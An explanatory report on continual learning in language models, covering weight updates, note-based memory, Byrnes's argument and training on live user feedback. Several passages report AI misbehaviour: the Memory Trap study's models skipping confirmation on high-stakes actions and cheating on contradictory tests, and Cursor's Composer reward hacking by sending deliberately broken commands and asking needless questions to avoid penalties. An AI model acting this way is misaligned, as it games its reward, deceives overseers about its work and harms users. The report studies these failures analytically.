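Self-distillation gained 48 points from the same 100 scenarios, while in-context learning ended slightly below where it began. The 61.2% figure is the better measure of learning, because the final score includes scenarios the model had trained on. Reusing records accounted for much of the gain. Self-distillation reached 45.3% when records expired after one update and 75.2% when they lasted for up to 50 updates. REINFORCE++ improved as this limit rose to 25 updates but collapsed at 50.

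The comparison puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, though, because its input held raw feedback that hadn't been condensed into lessons, and the oldest entries were dropped as space ran short. In Dong and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, raw records in the input helped much less than lessons did. CLaaS therefore shows that changing the weights can beat a crude form of in-context learning when there is only a small amount of experience, but it doesn't show that changing the weights would beat a good form.

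Fallah and colleagues also chose the training settings by hand after trying many on this task. Learning rates that were too high made the model collapse within one or two groups of 20 scenarios. A system learning from real customers couldn't repeat the same interactions with better settings.

### Models that write their own training data

O'Neill and colleagues had another model write their varied examples. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own. Their system, SEAL, gives a model a passage of text and has it write a "self-edit", which in this case is a list of the passage's implications. The model trains an adapter on the list and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In symbols, supervised fine-tuning on the self-edit $s$ turns the weights $\theta$ into $\theta'$, and the reward depends on how well $\theta'$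 does:

$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, s), \qquad r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ answers better than } \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An outer loop then trains the model to write more edits like the successful ones. For each passage, Zweiger and colleagues rewarded only the best of five edits. With SEAL, the model thus learns to prepare its own training material, which is a small change to the update procedure $U$ and so a narrow form of recursive self-improvement.

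A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions before any training on the passages. Training on the passages alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications written by the untrained model raised it to 39.7%, and adding those written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, raised it to 46.3%. SEAL reached 47.0% after two rounds of the outer loop. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8%, compared with 39.4% using GPT-4.1's implications.

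In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, each with a few worked examples. It could rotate or flip the examples to make more, and it set its own learning rate. Its success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after. Zweiger and colleagues had picked the eight test puzzles because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings, and it solved all eight with settings designed by people.

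SEAL did not solve forgetting. When the model learned passages one after another, its scores on earlier ones gradually declined, though they didn't collapse. The method is also slow, because testing one edit means training and evaluating a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five edits per passage would take four to six hours if run one edit at a time. Every passage also needs a set of questions with known answers, which ordinary work doesn't supply. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write the questions too, but a model that misread a passage might write questions that reward the misreading.

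SEAL gives the model a fixed template for its edits. A successor, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), searches over ways of writing those edits, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper defines a self-edit broadly enough to include rewriting the software around a model, but it tests only training data and settings, as SEAL does.

Some researchers skip training data and have a model edit weights directly. The Rio Times describes a blog post by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. A change that small probably brought out an ability the model already had. The experiment also involved a strong model improving a weak one rather than a model learning from its own work.

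### Parts that update at different speeds

Google Research has tried to design a network that can keep learning. Its Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger core model. According to Transformer, the core stays frozen while the module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. An unexpected detail, such as a user's firm closing its books in March, would cause a larger change than a routine one. This counts as continual learning only if the module keeps its changes after the conversation ends.

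Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to a series of parts that update at different rates. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. Suppose one part updates after every message and another after every thousand. A client's unusual request would change the fast part but barely affect the slow one, while a rule that came up every day would gradually change both. The slow part would forget less because fewer passing events would change it.

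Google's demonstration model, HOPE, comes in sizes from 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. It predicted text more accurately than a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, and scored higher on tests of common-sense reasoning. HOPE and Titans also did better than two rival designs at finding a particular detail in a long text, which tests memory within one input. The benchmarks did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings.

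Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning was not new and that Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". In his view, a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. Nested Learning still relies on people to supply neatly packaged data. Liu added that when several parts learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

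Liu's objection is right about what Google has shown, and Ali Behrouz, the Nested Learning paper's lead author, also doubts that the method is enough. Online Experiential Learning and CLaaS go further than Google on one of Liu's points because their data comes from what the model did, though people still chose the game or attack it would face. Nobody has yet tested HOPE's design at the size of a leading commercial model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights, several hundred times as many as the HOPE models tested so far.

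### Practical obstacles

A company that wants a model to learn from each user has to decide whether users share weights. Storing a separate full copy for each user is impractical for most products. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million copies would need 16 million gigabytes. Adapters make storage manageable because each needs only about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer.

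Training the adapters is a bigger expense. If each user's adapter needed 100 updates a day, at the 5 to 10 seconds each that CLaaS takes, one processor could handle updates for roughly 90 to 170 users, and a million users would need 6,000 to 12,000 processors for training alone. Those figures are for an 8-billion-weight model, and a leading model would cost far more per update.

Separate adapters also lose the pooling that Patel's argument depends on. A shared model would keep it, but one customer's confidential information could appear in another's answers, and one lesson could interfere with another. O'Neill and colleagues tried to limit such interference with a penalty that kept successive adapters from changing the model in overlapping ways. The penalty reduced the overlap but didn't clearly improve retention.

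Somebody or something must also choose what the model learns. Users make mistakes, change their minds and sometimes lie. Transformer points out that if a model updated on all feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. CLaaS avoided this problem by using a program that could judge every reply, and SEAL had an answer key. The Microsoft method needs neither, but it let through false lessons about Sokoban.

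Each update needs a check, because tests of the old weights may not apply to the new ones. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for a model that keeps learning after release. Gabe Goodhart, an architect of open AI systems at IBM, says companies trust a model with fixed weights because what worked yesterday should work today, whereas a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users.

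Small losses are particularly hard to catch. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 90% right has a margin of error of about two points, so a loss of half a point would look like chance. Thirty daily losses of that size would add up to 15 points. The company would therefore have to compare each new version with the original as well as with yesterday's. The preprint on self-editing that The Rio Times covered calls for a person to approve every self-made model. A company could do that for a few versions a year, but not for a million adapters that change every day. Automatic tests could do most of the checking, and a separate adapter at least makes it easy to undo a bad update.

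### Use outside the laboratory

No frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models, is known to have deployed this kind of updating by late 2026. Such companies don't publish everything they do, so the lack of reports is not proof, but the public descriptions all suggest that none has. The publication Transformer reported early in 2026 that a frontier model's weights are frozen once it is deployed. Google lets customers train adapters for its Gemini models, but the customers supply the data and decide when to train. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. If he meant learning in the weights, his prediction had not come true in any released product.

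Smaller companies have come closer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, frequently retrains its model on selected turns from users' sessions. Inc. Russia reports on Trajectory, an 18-person start-up that raised $45 million to sell automatic retraining. Customers connect an open model to their applications, collect feedback on its work and train it further on that feedback. Harvey and Rogo, for example, use the platform to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts and valuing businesses. Trajectory's founders insist on keeping people in control of the training. The article gives no measurements of how much the models improve.

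The large developers may also doubt that they need to change the weights. One possible reason, set out in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, is that if a new employee takes six months to become useful, a context window that could hold six months of work might let a frozen model learn the same job.

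## Learning through notes and context while the weights stay fixed

Six months of work would not fit into today's context windows, so agents that learn on the job mostly keep notes. An agent finishes a task, writes down a lesson and looks it up when a similar task appears.

### One lesson from start to finish

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the cycle in enough detail to follow a single lesson. The agent serves customers of a simulated bank and keeps notes in a memory service called Spark. The example below uses an invented customer and invented cards, but its steps come from the experiment.

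1. A frequent traveller asks for the card with the most cash back and refuses to pay an annual fee. The agent searches the bank's policy documents and its notes, which are still empty. It applies for a Silver card in her name.
2. After the conversation, the agent learns that the outcome was wrong. It receives the correct actions and a list of how they differ from its own. It should have applied for the Green card.
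3. The agent writes a rule: *when* a frequent traveller wants the most cash back and refuses an annual fee, *then* apply for the Green card. It also writes the question that a future agent would probably ask when looking for this rule. A program rejects the rule if it leaves out an essential detail, such as the name of the card.
4. Spark filters out malicious or worthless notes and merges duplicates.
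5. The request comes up again in a new conversation. A reminder tells the agent to search its notes before it answers. Once it finds the rule, it has to follow it or explain why it doesn't apply to this customer.
6. The agent rates the rule, and the rating affects how high the rule appears in later searches.

The agent can save notes only after a conversation has ended, so a confident mistake can't become a rule before the result is known. When the agent succeeds, it has to work out which earlier action solved the problem, because its last action is often a goodbye or a transfer to a colleague. If it fails and nobody supplies the right answer, it may record only what to avoid.

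### An experiment with 97 banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested this cycle on the banking section of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a customer played by another language model. The agent can search about 700 policy documents and change a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

The agent went through the full set of 97 tasks four times. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between conversations. A second version was told after each conversation only whether it had been right or wrong. A third was also told the correct actions after each failure. The researchers ran all three versions with Mistral Large, a model with publicly available weights, and the first and third with Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

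| Model | Feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Successes repeated in the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

For Mistral Large, the verdict raised success to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The gain from the verdict is small in absolute terms, at about 15 extra successes in 388 conversations (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points). A verdict helps an agent keep a solution it has already found much more than it helps the agent find one. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 5 with verdicts and 22 with corrections.

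Even with corrections, 62 of the 97 tasks stayed unsolved, although the agent had seen the right actions for each of them. On the fourth trial, it succeeded at 23 of the 97. Knowing the right rule is evidently not enough in this benchmark. When other researchers put the relevant policy documents directly into the input, the best models solved only about 40% of the tasks.

By the time an agent first attempted a later task, its notes already held lessons from most of the earlier ones. The notes helped when a task was repeated, but on first attempts, agents with notes did about as well as agents without them. The result shows no sign of cumulative learning. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark's tasks have little in common, which is plausible.

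So the notes may have been just a list of stored answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation. They add that each model also improved when it used notes written by the other. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would help whichever model used them. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an agent can learn from feedback to handle recurring requests, which make up much of office work.

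The figures are optimistic for two other reasons. The feedback was always right, whereas real customers may complain about good advice or never report bad advice. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark. They released their data and code, so outsiders can check the results, but they ran each version only once.

### Lessons that are too broad

A note can accurately describe what happened and still mislead an agent. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the model wrote a note about this preference. Most notes turned the request into a standing rule. On a five-level scale of scope, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction.

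In a new session, the researchers loaded a note and gave the model a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as changing where a company sends its payments. In every task, asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so 66 to 81% of the time, depending on the set of tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so 35 to 58% of the time.

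Liang and colleagues separate mistakes in writing notes from mistakes in using them. Let $S(H)$ be the situations to which the user's original instruction applies, and $S(m)$ the situations that the note covers. The agent has made a writing mistake if the note covers too much:

$$S(m)\setminus S(H) \neq \varnothing$$

If the user meant only clean-ups but the note doesn't say so, an agent that follows the note exactly will skip confirmation on everything. If clean-ups make up 5% of its later work, skipping confirmation will be wrong in the other 95%. A mistake in use happens when the agent applies a memory outside $S(m)$. To measure this, the researchers replaced the notes with full transcripts of the original sessions, which keep the instruction in context. The two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases, so better notes would reduce the problem but not remove it.

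The researchers chose only test tasks that fell outside the original instruction, so these percentages don't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary work. The pattern also extends beyond permissions. In another experiment, models correctly updated outdated software tests and took notes as they went. They then attempted programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of these tasks without notes and on 74% with them, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

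Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose testing each lesson before storing it. Suppose an agent that shops online learns to sort products by price. This helps when the customer wants the cheapest kettle and hurts when she wants the most reliable one. Their system applies the lesson temporarily and measures three things. $G$ is the average gain on tasks where the lesson should help, $P$ is the share of failures on tasks that merely look similar, and $D$ is the damage to tasks that the agent could already do. The system stores the lesson only if

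$$G \ge \eta, \qquad P \le \delta, \qquad D \le \beta$$

where $\eta$, $\delta$ and $\beta$ are limits set in advance. If the lesson helps but fails on a recognisable group of look-alikes, the system narrows the conditions for using it and tests it once more. Tang and colleagues report that only 3.6% of the lessons stored in this way were harmful. The method needs a stock of test cases and an automatic way to judge each one. A web shop can provide both, but a firm that advises clients on opening a second shop can't rerun last year's decisions.

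### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Most memory systems combine and rewrite their lessons as new experience arrives. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this can destroy the knowledge the lessons were meant to preserve. They used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles without any memory. It then went through them repeatedly, revising its lessons after each puzzle with the correct solution provided. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles together, it still solved every one.

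The difference arises because an agent that revises after every puzzle builds on its own earlier summaries, so a small error in one becomes part of the next. To find out which step caused the problem, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same experience in the same order and changed only what it could do with its notes.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
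| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without editing them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Some of the loss came from writing lessons at all, since even the best method of writing them performed worse than keeping the records. The models grouped unrelated puzzles together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted a lesson too closely to the few examples they had seen. In a simulated web shop, removing a single bad lesson from the notes raised the success rate, because that lesson had led the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the product.

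The result seems to contradict the Sokoban experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which lessons helped a model more than raw records did. The quality of the records probably explains the difference. GPT-5.4 had correct solutions, which are useful as they stand, while the small Sokoban model had records of mostly lost games, which need some interpretation.

Stronger models also decline, although some keep part of their gains. When Zhang and colleagues let agents manage their notes as they liked, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%, so it would have done better without notes.

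*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) had already described the most abrupt form of this problem, which it calls context collapse. A model that rewrites all its notes at every step may suddenly replace a long, detailed set with a short, vague one. The paper also describes a milder "brevity bias", a drift towards short, generic advice. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction, the summarising that agents do when their input fills up, lost 60% of the facts and dropped restrictions on the agent's behaviour without warning.

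### Conflicting notes and limited room

Two lessons can each be right and still conflict. The rule "refund first, investigate later" might suit small purchases and be disastrous for large ones. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate sets of notes for different kinds of task, and moves a rule into the general set only if it has worked across several of them. Tablan and colleagues have the agent merge the two rules into one with a branch for each case, if it can tell from what the customer says or does which case applies. Both methods depend on noticing the conflict. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), when nobody notices a false statement in the agent's input, the agent accepts it as established and bases its later plans on it.

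An agent could avoid many of these problems by keeping everything in its input, but space there is limited. Long inputs can also change how a model behaves. *Context Engineering* reports that a Gemini 2.5 agent playing Pokémon began to repeat its past actions instead of making new plans once its input passed about 100,000 tokens. Length alone may not be the cause, because when Zhang and colleagues padded their model's input to about 790,000 tokens, its accuracy changed by less than four percentage points. Irrelevant padding is probably easier for a model to ignore than a long record of its own moves.

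*LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose inputs keep growing, compares some ways to save space in the context window. A harness can delete old material by fixed rules, show the model how much space is left, or let it move information into files. It can also let the model process data with a program and read only the result.

The aim is to fit more useful experience into the context, which is different from using fewer tokens. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) demonstrates this with agents that repeatedly try to improve a solution. After the first tenth of a run, 10.2% of the baseline agent's attempts beat all earlier ones. Compaction lowered this share to 9.7%, while folding raised it to 12.0%. Folding gave the agent access to more of its past attempts and used about a third fewer tokens than the baseline.

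### Byrnes's argument

These are faults in how agents write, store and use notes, and better engineering might fix many of them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a deeper limit would remain, because no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert at 35. Notes help an agent keep track of information, but a person who learns a field also acquires new ways of thinking about it. Byrnes uses the term "real" continual learning only for systems that can do this.

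He mainly argues against the idea that a model could pick up this ability by imitating people, who have it. His example is a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning. It starts with no knowledge of the game Breakout and improves over a million rounds of practice. Suppose engineers record its moves throughout, train a transformer to predict them, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

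Let $x_t$ be the screen at step $t$ and $a_t$ the move. The game player chooses its move with weights $w_t$, which its experience $e_t$ keeps changing. The imitator has to predict the move from the screens and moves so far, with weights $\theta$ that stay fixed:

$$a_t = f(w_t, x_t), \quad w_{t+1} = U(w_t, e_t) \qquad\qquad \hat a_t = g_\theta(x_1, a_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Training brings $\hat a_t$ close to $a_t$ on the recorded games, so the imitator may become good at copying the moves of a beginner or an expert. Byrnes asks what happens after the record ends. The original player would keep improving, perhaps with strategies nobody has seen, because $U$ keeps changing its weights. To do the same, the imitator would have to work out within its own calculations what millions of such changes would have done to another network. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice, because the only realistic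 way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to run them, and a system that runs them is learning by $U$ rather than by imitation.

He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because its training data contains plenty of writing by people who know some. But in his view, the model can't imitate the process that changes Joe during that month, at least not well enough to simulate a person spending years building a field that doesn't exist yet.

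In another of Byrnes's thought experiments, engineers train a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks into its input. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at hard questions the books don't answer outright, because each sentence relates one unfamiliar concept to another and the model would have to work them all out again for every token it produced. A student with the same books would struggle too, but after some weeks she would start to understand them because her brain had changed. If she could send her notes back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much.

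Byrnes limits the claim. He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could search every possible program and find the learner it is imitating. He also accepts that in-context learning can reproduce the effect of a few weight updates, so a frozen model might match what people learn in a minute. He doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

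### Replies to Byrnes

The most direct reply is that leading models don't learn only by imitation. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards success however the model achieves it. When a long task requires learning something along the way, this training favours models that learn well within their context and write notes they can use later. Byrnes answers that reinforcement learning doesn't help, because the finished model still can't update its weights. The dispute therefore depends less on imitation than on how much a model can learn within its context.

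On that point, the two sides disagree about how many steps a model can take. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, each building only on the ones before it. If eigenvectors make sense only to someone who understands matrix multiplication, a model new to both may run out of layers. Byrnes's critics point out that a model can write down an intermediate conclusion and read it back, which gives it as many further steps as it needs. It might write an explanation of matrices that suits its early layers, then use that explanation to work through eigenvectors. Byrnes replies that the explanation is just another page of the textbook, which the model has to understand from scratch each time.

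Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are still only predicting its result. Some researchers have trained transformers on records of reinforcement learners improving at a task, and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes doubts that they did. If a man watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game and then wins on his own second try, he has learned how to beat that game, not how to learn. A convincing result would show a transformer beating every score in its training records with a strategy that doesn't appear in them.

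One could also accept most of the argument but deny that it matters for most work. The banking agent could learn which card to apply for from a one-sentence rule, without needing a new concept of a credit card. Byrnes himself gives some support to this reply. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code could finish programming tasks that take professionals eight hours just by recombining what they knew, without learning anything new. If broad initial training already covers the concepts a job requires, notes have to supply only the local facts and customs. His argument then applies mainly to work that creates new concepts, such as founding a branch of mathematics. Much of the strong conclusion about surpassing people could still hold under that restriction, but a claim that AI would surpass the best scientists would not.

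The remaining reply is that an agent could rely on notes for a few months, and its developer could then train the useful ones into the next version's weights, as Online Experiential Learning does on a small scale. Byrnes agrees that such a system would count as a real learning algorithm, because it changes the weights. But he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and absorb them this way. Critics have pointed to systems that improve at mathematics by training on their own checked proofs. Byrnes objects that these systems rely on a program to verify each proof, while people developed mathematics without one.

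Training on notes would also copy their faults into the weights. An engineer who finds a rule such as "never ask for confirmation" in an agent's notes can delete it. Once the rule is in the weights, it is much harder to find, and removing it may take another round of training.

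## Learning from users in live products

Outside games and checkable mathematics, the usable feedback that premise 4 requires comes mainly from users. They accept a suggestion, undo it, complain, say thank you or leave. A product with many users collects huge numbers of these reactions, but it is hard to turn them into a reward that rises only when the work gets better.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

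Cursor's coding tool includes Composer, a language model that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions.

Most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite closely, but Jackson and colleagues say that the programmer is much harder to imitate. Training on real sessions avoids the problem. It works as a loop:

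1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to people who use the tool's "Auto" setting, which chooses a model for them. Software in the tool records how they respond.
2. The company collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which contains tasks from the company's own engineering work.
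5. If the tests reveal no significant losses, Cursor releases the new version and the loop begins again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the data fully or nearly on-policy. User reactions are a noisy reward, and each update needs a large batch of them to show progress. Using older data would make progress harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

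Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures itself, without the number of users, the starting rates or margins of error. If the percentages are relative and 80% of edits stayed in the code before, about 81.8% would stay afterwards. A gain of that size is useful in a product with many users, but the test doesn't show whether gains keep adding up over hundreds of cycles.

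### Two ways to earn reward without better work

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer learned to send deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding every example with a broken command, so sending one could never lead to a penalty.

A simple reward scheme explains the incentive. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task with probability $p$. A discarded example has no effect on training, which is the same as earning 0. The average rewards are

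$$\text{real attempt: } p - (1-p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{broken command: } 0$$

A broken command earns more than a real attempt whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.2$, for example, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. In this scheme, they would earn −1, which is the least a real attempt can earn.

In the other hack, Composer learned to respond to risky requests with a clarifying question. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This hack was harder to spot because programmers do want a question when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

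This hack can also inflate the company's statistics. Suppose Composer edits the code for ten requests and users keep all but two risky edits. The survival rate is 80%. If Composer asks questions instead of making those two edits, the rate rises to 100%, although users have no more working code than before. The survival rate therefore means little without the editing rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to detect. In a simulation, a hack simply raises the score, whereas real users complain, so each hack works like a bug report. They add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. In both hacks it did not, and engineers had to find and fix the flaw, so the loop could correct itself only with people watching it.

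Simulated training has the same problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of a later model, describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the missing code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find these workarounds.

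It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour loop. When it announced Composer 2.5, Cursor attributed the model's improvement to harder simulated tasks and a new way of giving written feedback, and didn't mention training on live reactions. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) reports that Cursor had removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 by July 2026. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had bought the company. A help page for Grok 4.6, a model the two companies offer for harder work, says that Composer remains available, but Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the whole product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. These changes didn't require Cursor to stop the loop, but they do mean that the published results describe a retired model.

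### Sorting what users write

Cursor's signals come mostly from what programmers do. Written replies contain more information, but a single message may mix several kinds. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word explanation of sales tax and then writes, "That's 300 words, and the rate is wrong. Could you use a bakery as the example? I also need an email to my landlord." The complaints about the length and the rate should change how the model answers similar requests. The bakery example is this user's preference, and the email is a separate task.

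Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, built a system that separates these parts before learning from them. It defines them by their relation to the original request. Let $V(x)$ be the set of fully correct answers to request $x$, and let $V(x;c)$ be the correct answers that also satisfy comment $c$. The system sorts each comment as follows:

$$c \text{ is } \begin{cases}\text{a fix} & \text{if } V(x;c) = V(x)\\ \text{a preference} & \text{if } \varnothing \ne V(x;c) \subsetneq V(x)\\ \text{unusable} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

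The comment about the tax rate is a fix because every correct answer has the right rate, while the comment about the bakery is a preference because only some correct answers mention one. The "unusable" category covers requests for something else, vague reactions and demands that conflict with the original request. The model itself classifies the comments by following written instructions.

One adapter is trained on fixes through self-distillation, with the fixes included in the teacher's input. A second adapter, trained on preferences, takes the request and the draft answer, then either leaves the draft unchanged or suggests a change relevant to the request. This should keep a user's preference for bakeries, for example, from affecting unrelated answers about tax.

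The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and a 14-billion-weight Mistral model. On MemoryBench, where another language model plays the user, average scores on new requests rose from 49.2 to 55.9 for the Qwen model and from 49.8 to 53.2 for the Mistral model. Four systems that stored the same feedback as external memory all scored below the untrained models.

Feedback from real users improved the Mistral model unevenly. Its score on IF-Eval, the test of following instructions, rose by 3.8 percentage points, but another model judged its answers to held-out user requests better than the original logged answers only about one percentage point more often than before. Much of the benefit came from learning when not to change an answer. Without examples of drafts that needed no change, the IF-Eval score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

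Li and colleagues also compared the feedback itself. They counted feedback as fully usable if it responded to the answer, identified a problem, was specific and told the model what to do. The first three rows of the table give shares of all comments, based on the Qwen model's sorting. The last row gives the share of tasks, based on the judgments of a separate, stronger model.

| | Simulated users | Real users |
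|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Preferences | 50.8% | 42.9% |
| Unusable comments | 25.6% | 37.7% |
| Tasks with fully usable feedback | 97.0% | 50.4% |

The gap in the last row hardly changed when the researchers compared similar kinds of task, at 96.7% and 54.0%. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a model would learn from real ones. But poor feedback may not fully explain the small gain on real requests, because the logged answers came from OpenAI's models and so were off-policy for both models in the study.

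### When learning from users turned into decay

Li and colleagues tested at most two rounds of updates, whereas *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models through nightly updates for up to a year. The main experiments used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model received 30 requests, such as one for men's loafers in a given size and price range, and tried to buy a suitable product. A judge chose which attempts were good enough to learn from, and overnight the system trained an adapter on those attempts and on lessons from recent days.

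Kongsilp varied the judge and usually ran each version five times. The table shows average scores out of 100 on shopping requests that the model never trained on. The starting score was about 13.

| Who judged the attempts | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's true score | 62 | 63 |
| A rule that read the user's stated verdict without error | – | 42 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 45 | 23 |
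| Nobody, so no learning took place | – | 14 |

After one week, the model seemed able to teach itself, but in the second week all nine runs in which it judged itself lost ground. Kongsilp then let five more runs, in which the model also received input from the user, continue for a year. Their average final score was 5, compared with 61 for one run that learned from the true score. Changing the adapter didn't stop the decline, even with designs meant to protect old learning.

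The self-judging models had accepted many failed attempts as lessons, 17 to 47% of the total. This is a likely cause of the decline, but it is unproven because those models also had second tries at failed tasks and extra training on the results, which the comparison runs lacked.

**Politeness** caused a faster collapse. Kongsilp used a separate, frozen model as the judge and showed it only the request and the user's reaction, so that the learner couldn't influence it. He also made the simulated users more like real people, some of whom are polite when they don't get what they asked for. One shopper whose order never went through wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this reaction the top score. Three of five runs learned from one to three such examples on the first night and fell to scores of 0 to 3 the next day. They never recovered, because a model that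 had stopped buying things had almost no successes left to learn from.

An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and departures as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. By day 14, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the runs that used the true score. The fifth, which had learned from a single polite departure on the first night, scored 0.

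**Too few lessons** may have caused the next decline. The four good runs fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. Because the judge rejected unclear reactions, these runs learned from about two attempts a day, while the runs with the true score learned from about twenty. Kongsilp doesn't claim to know the cause, since some earlier runs had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks. Giving the true-score runs only two lessons a day would help show whether too few lessons caused the decline.

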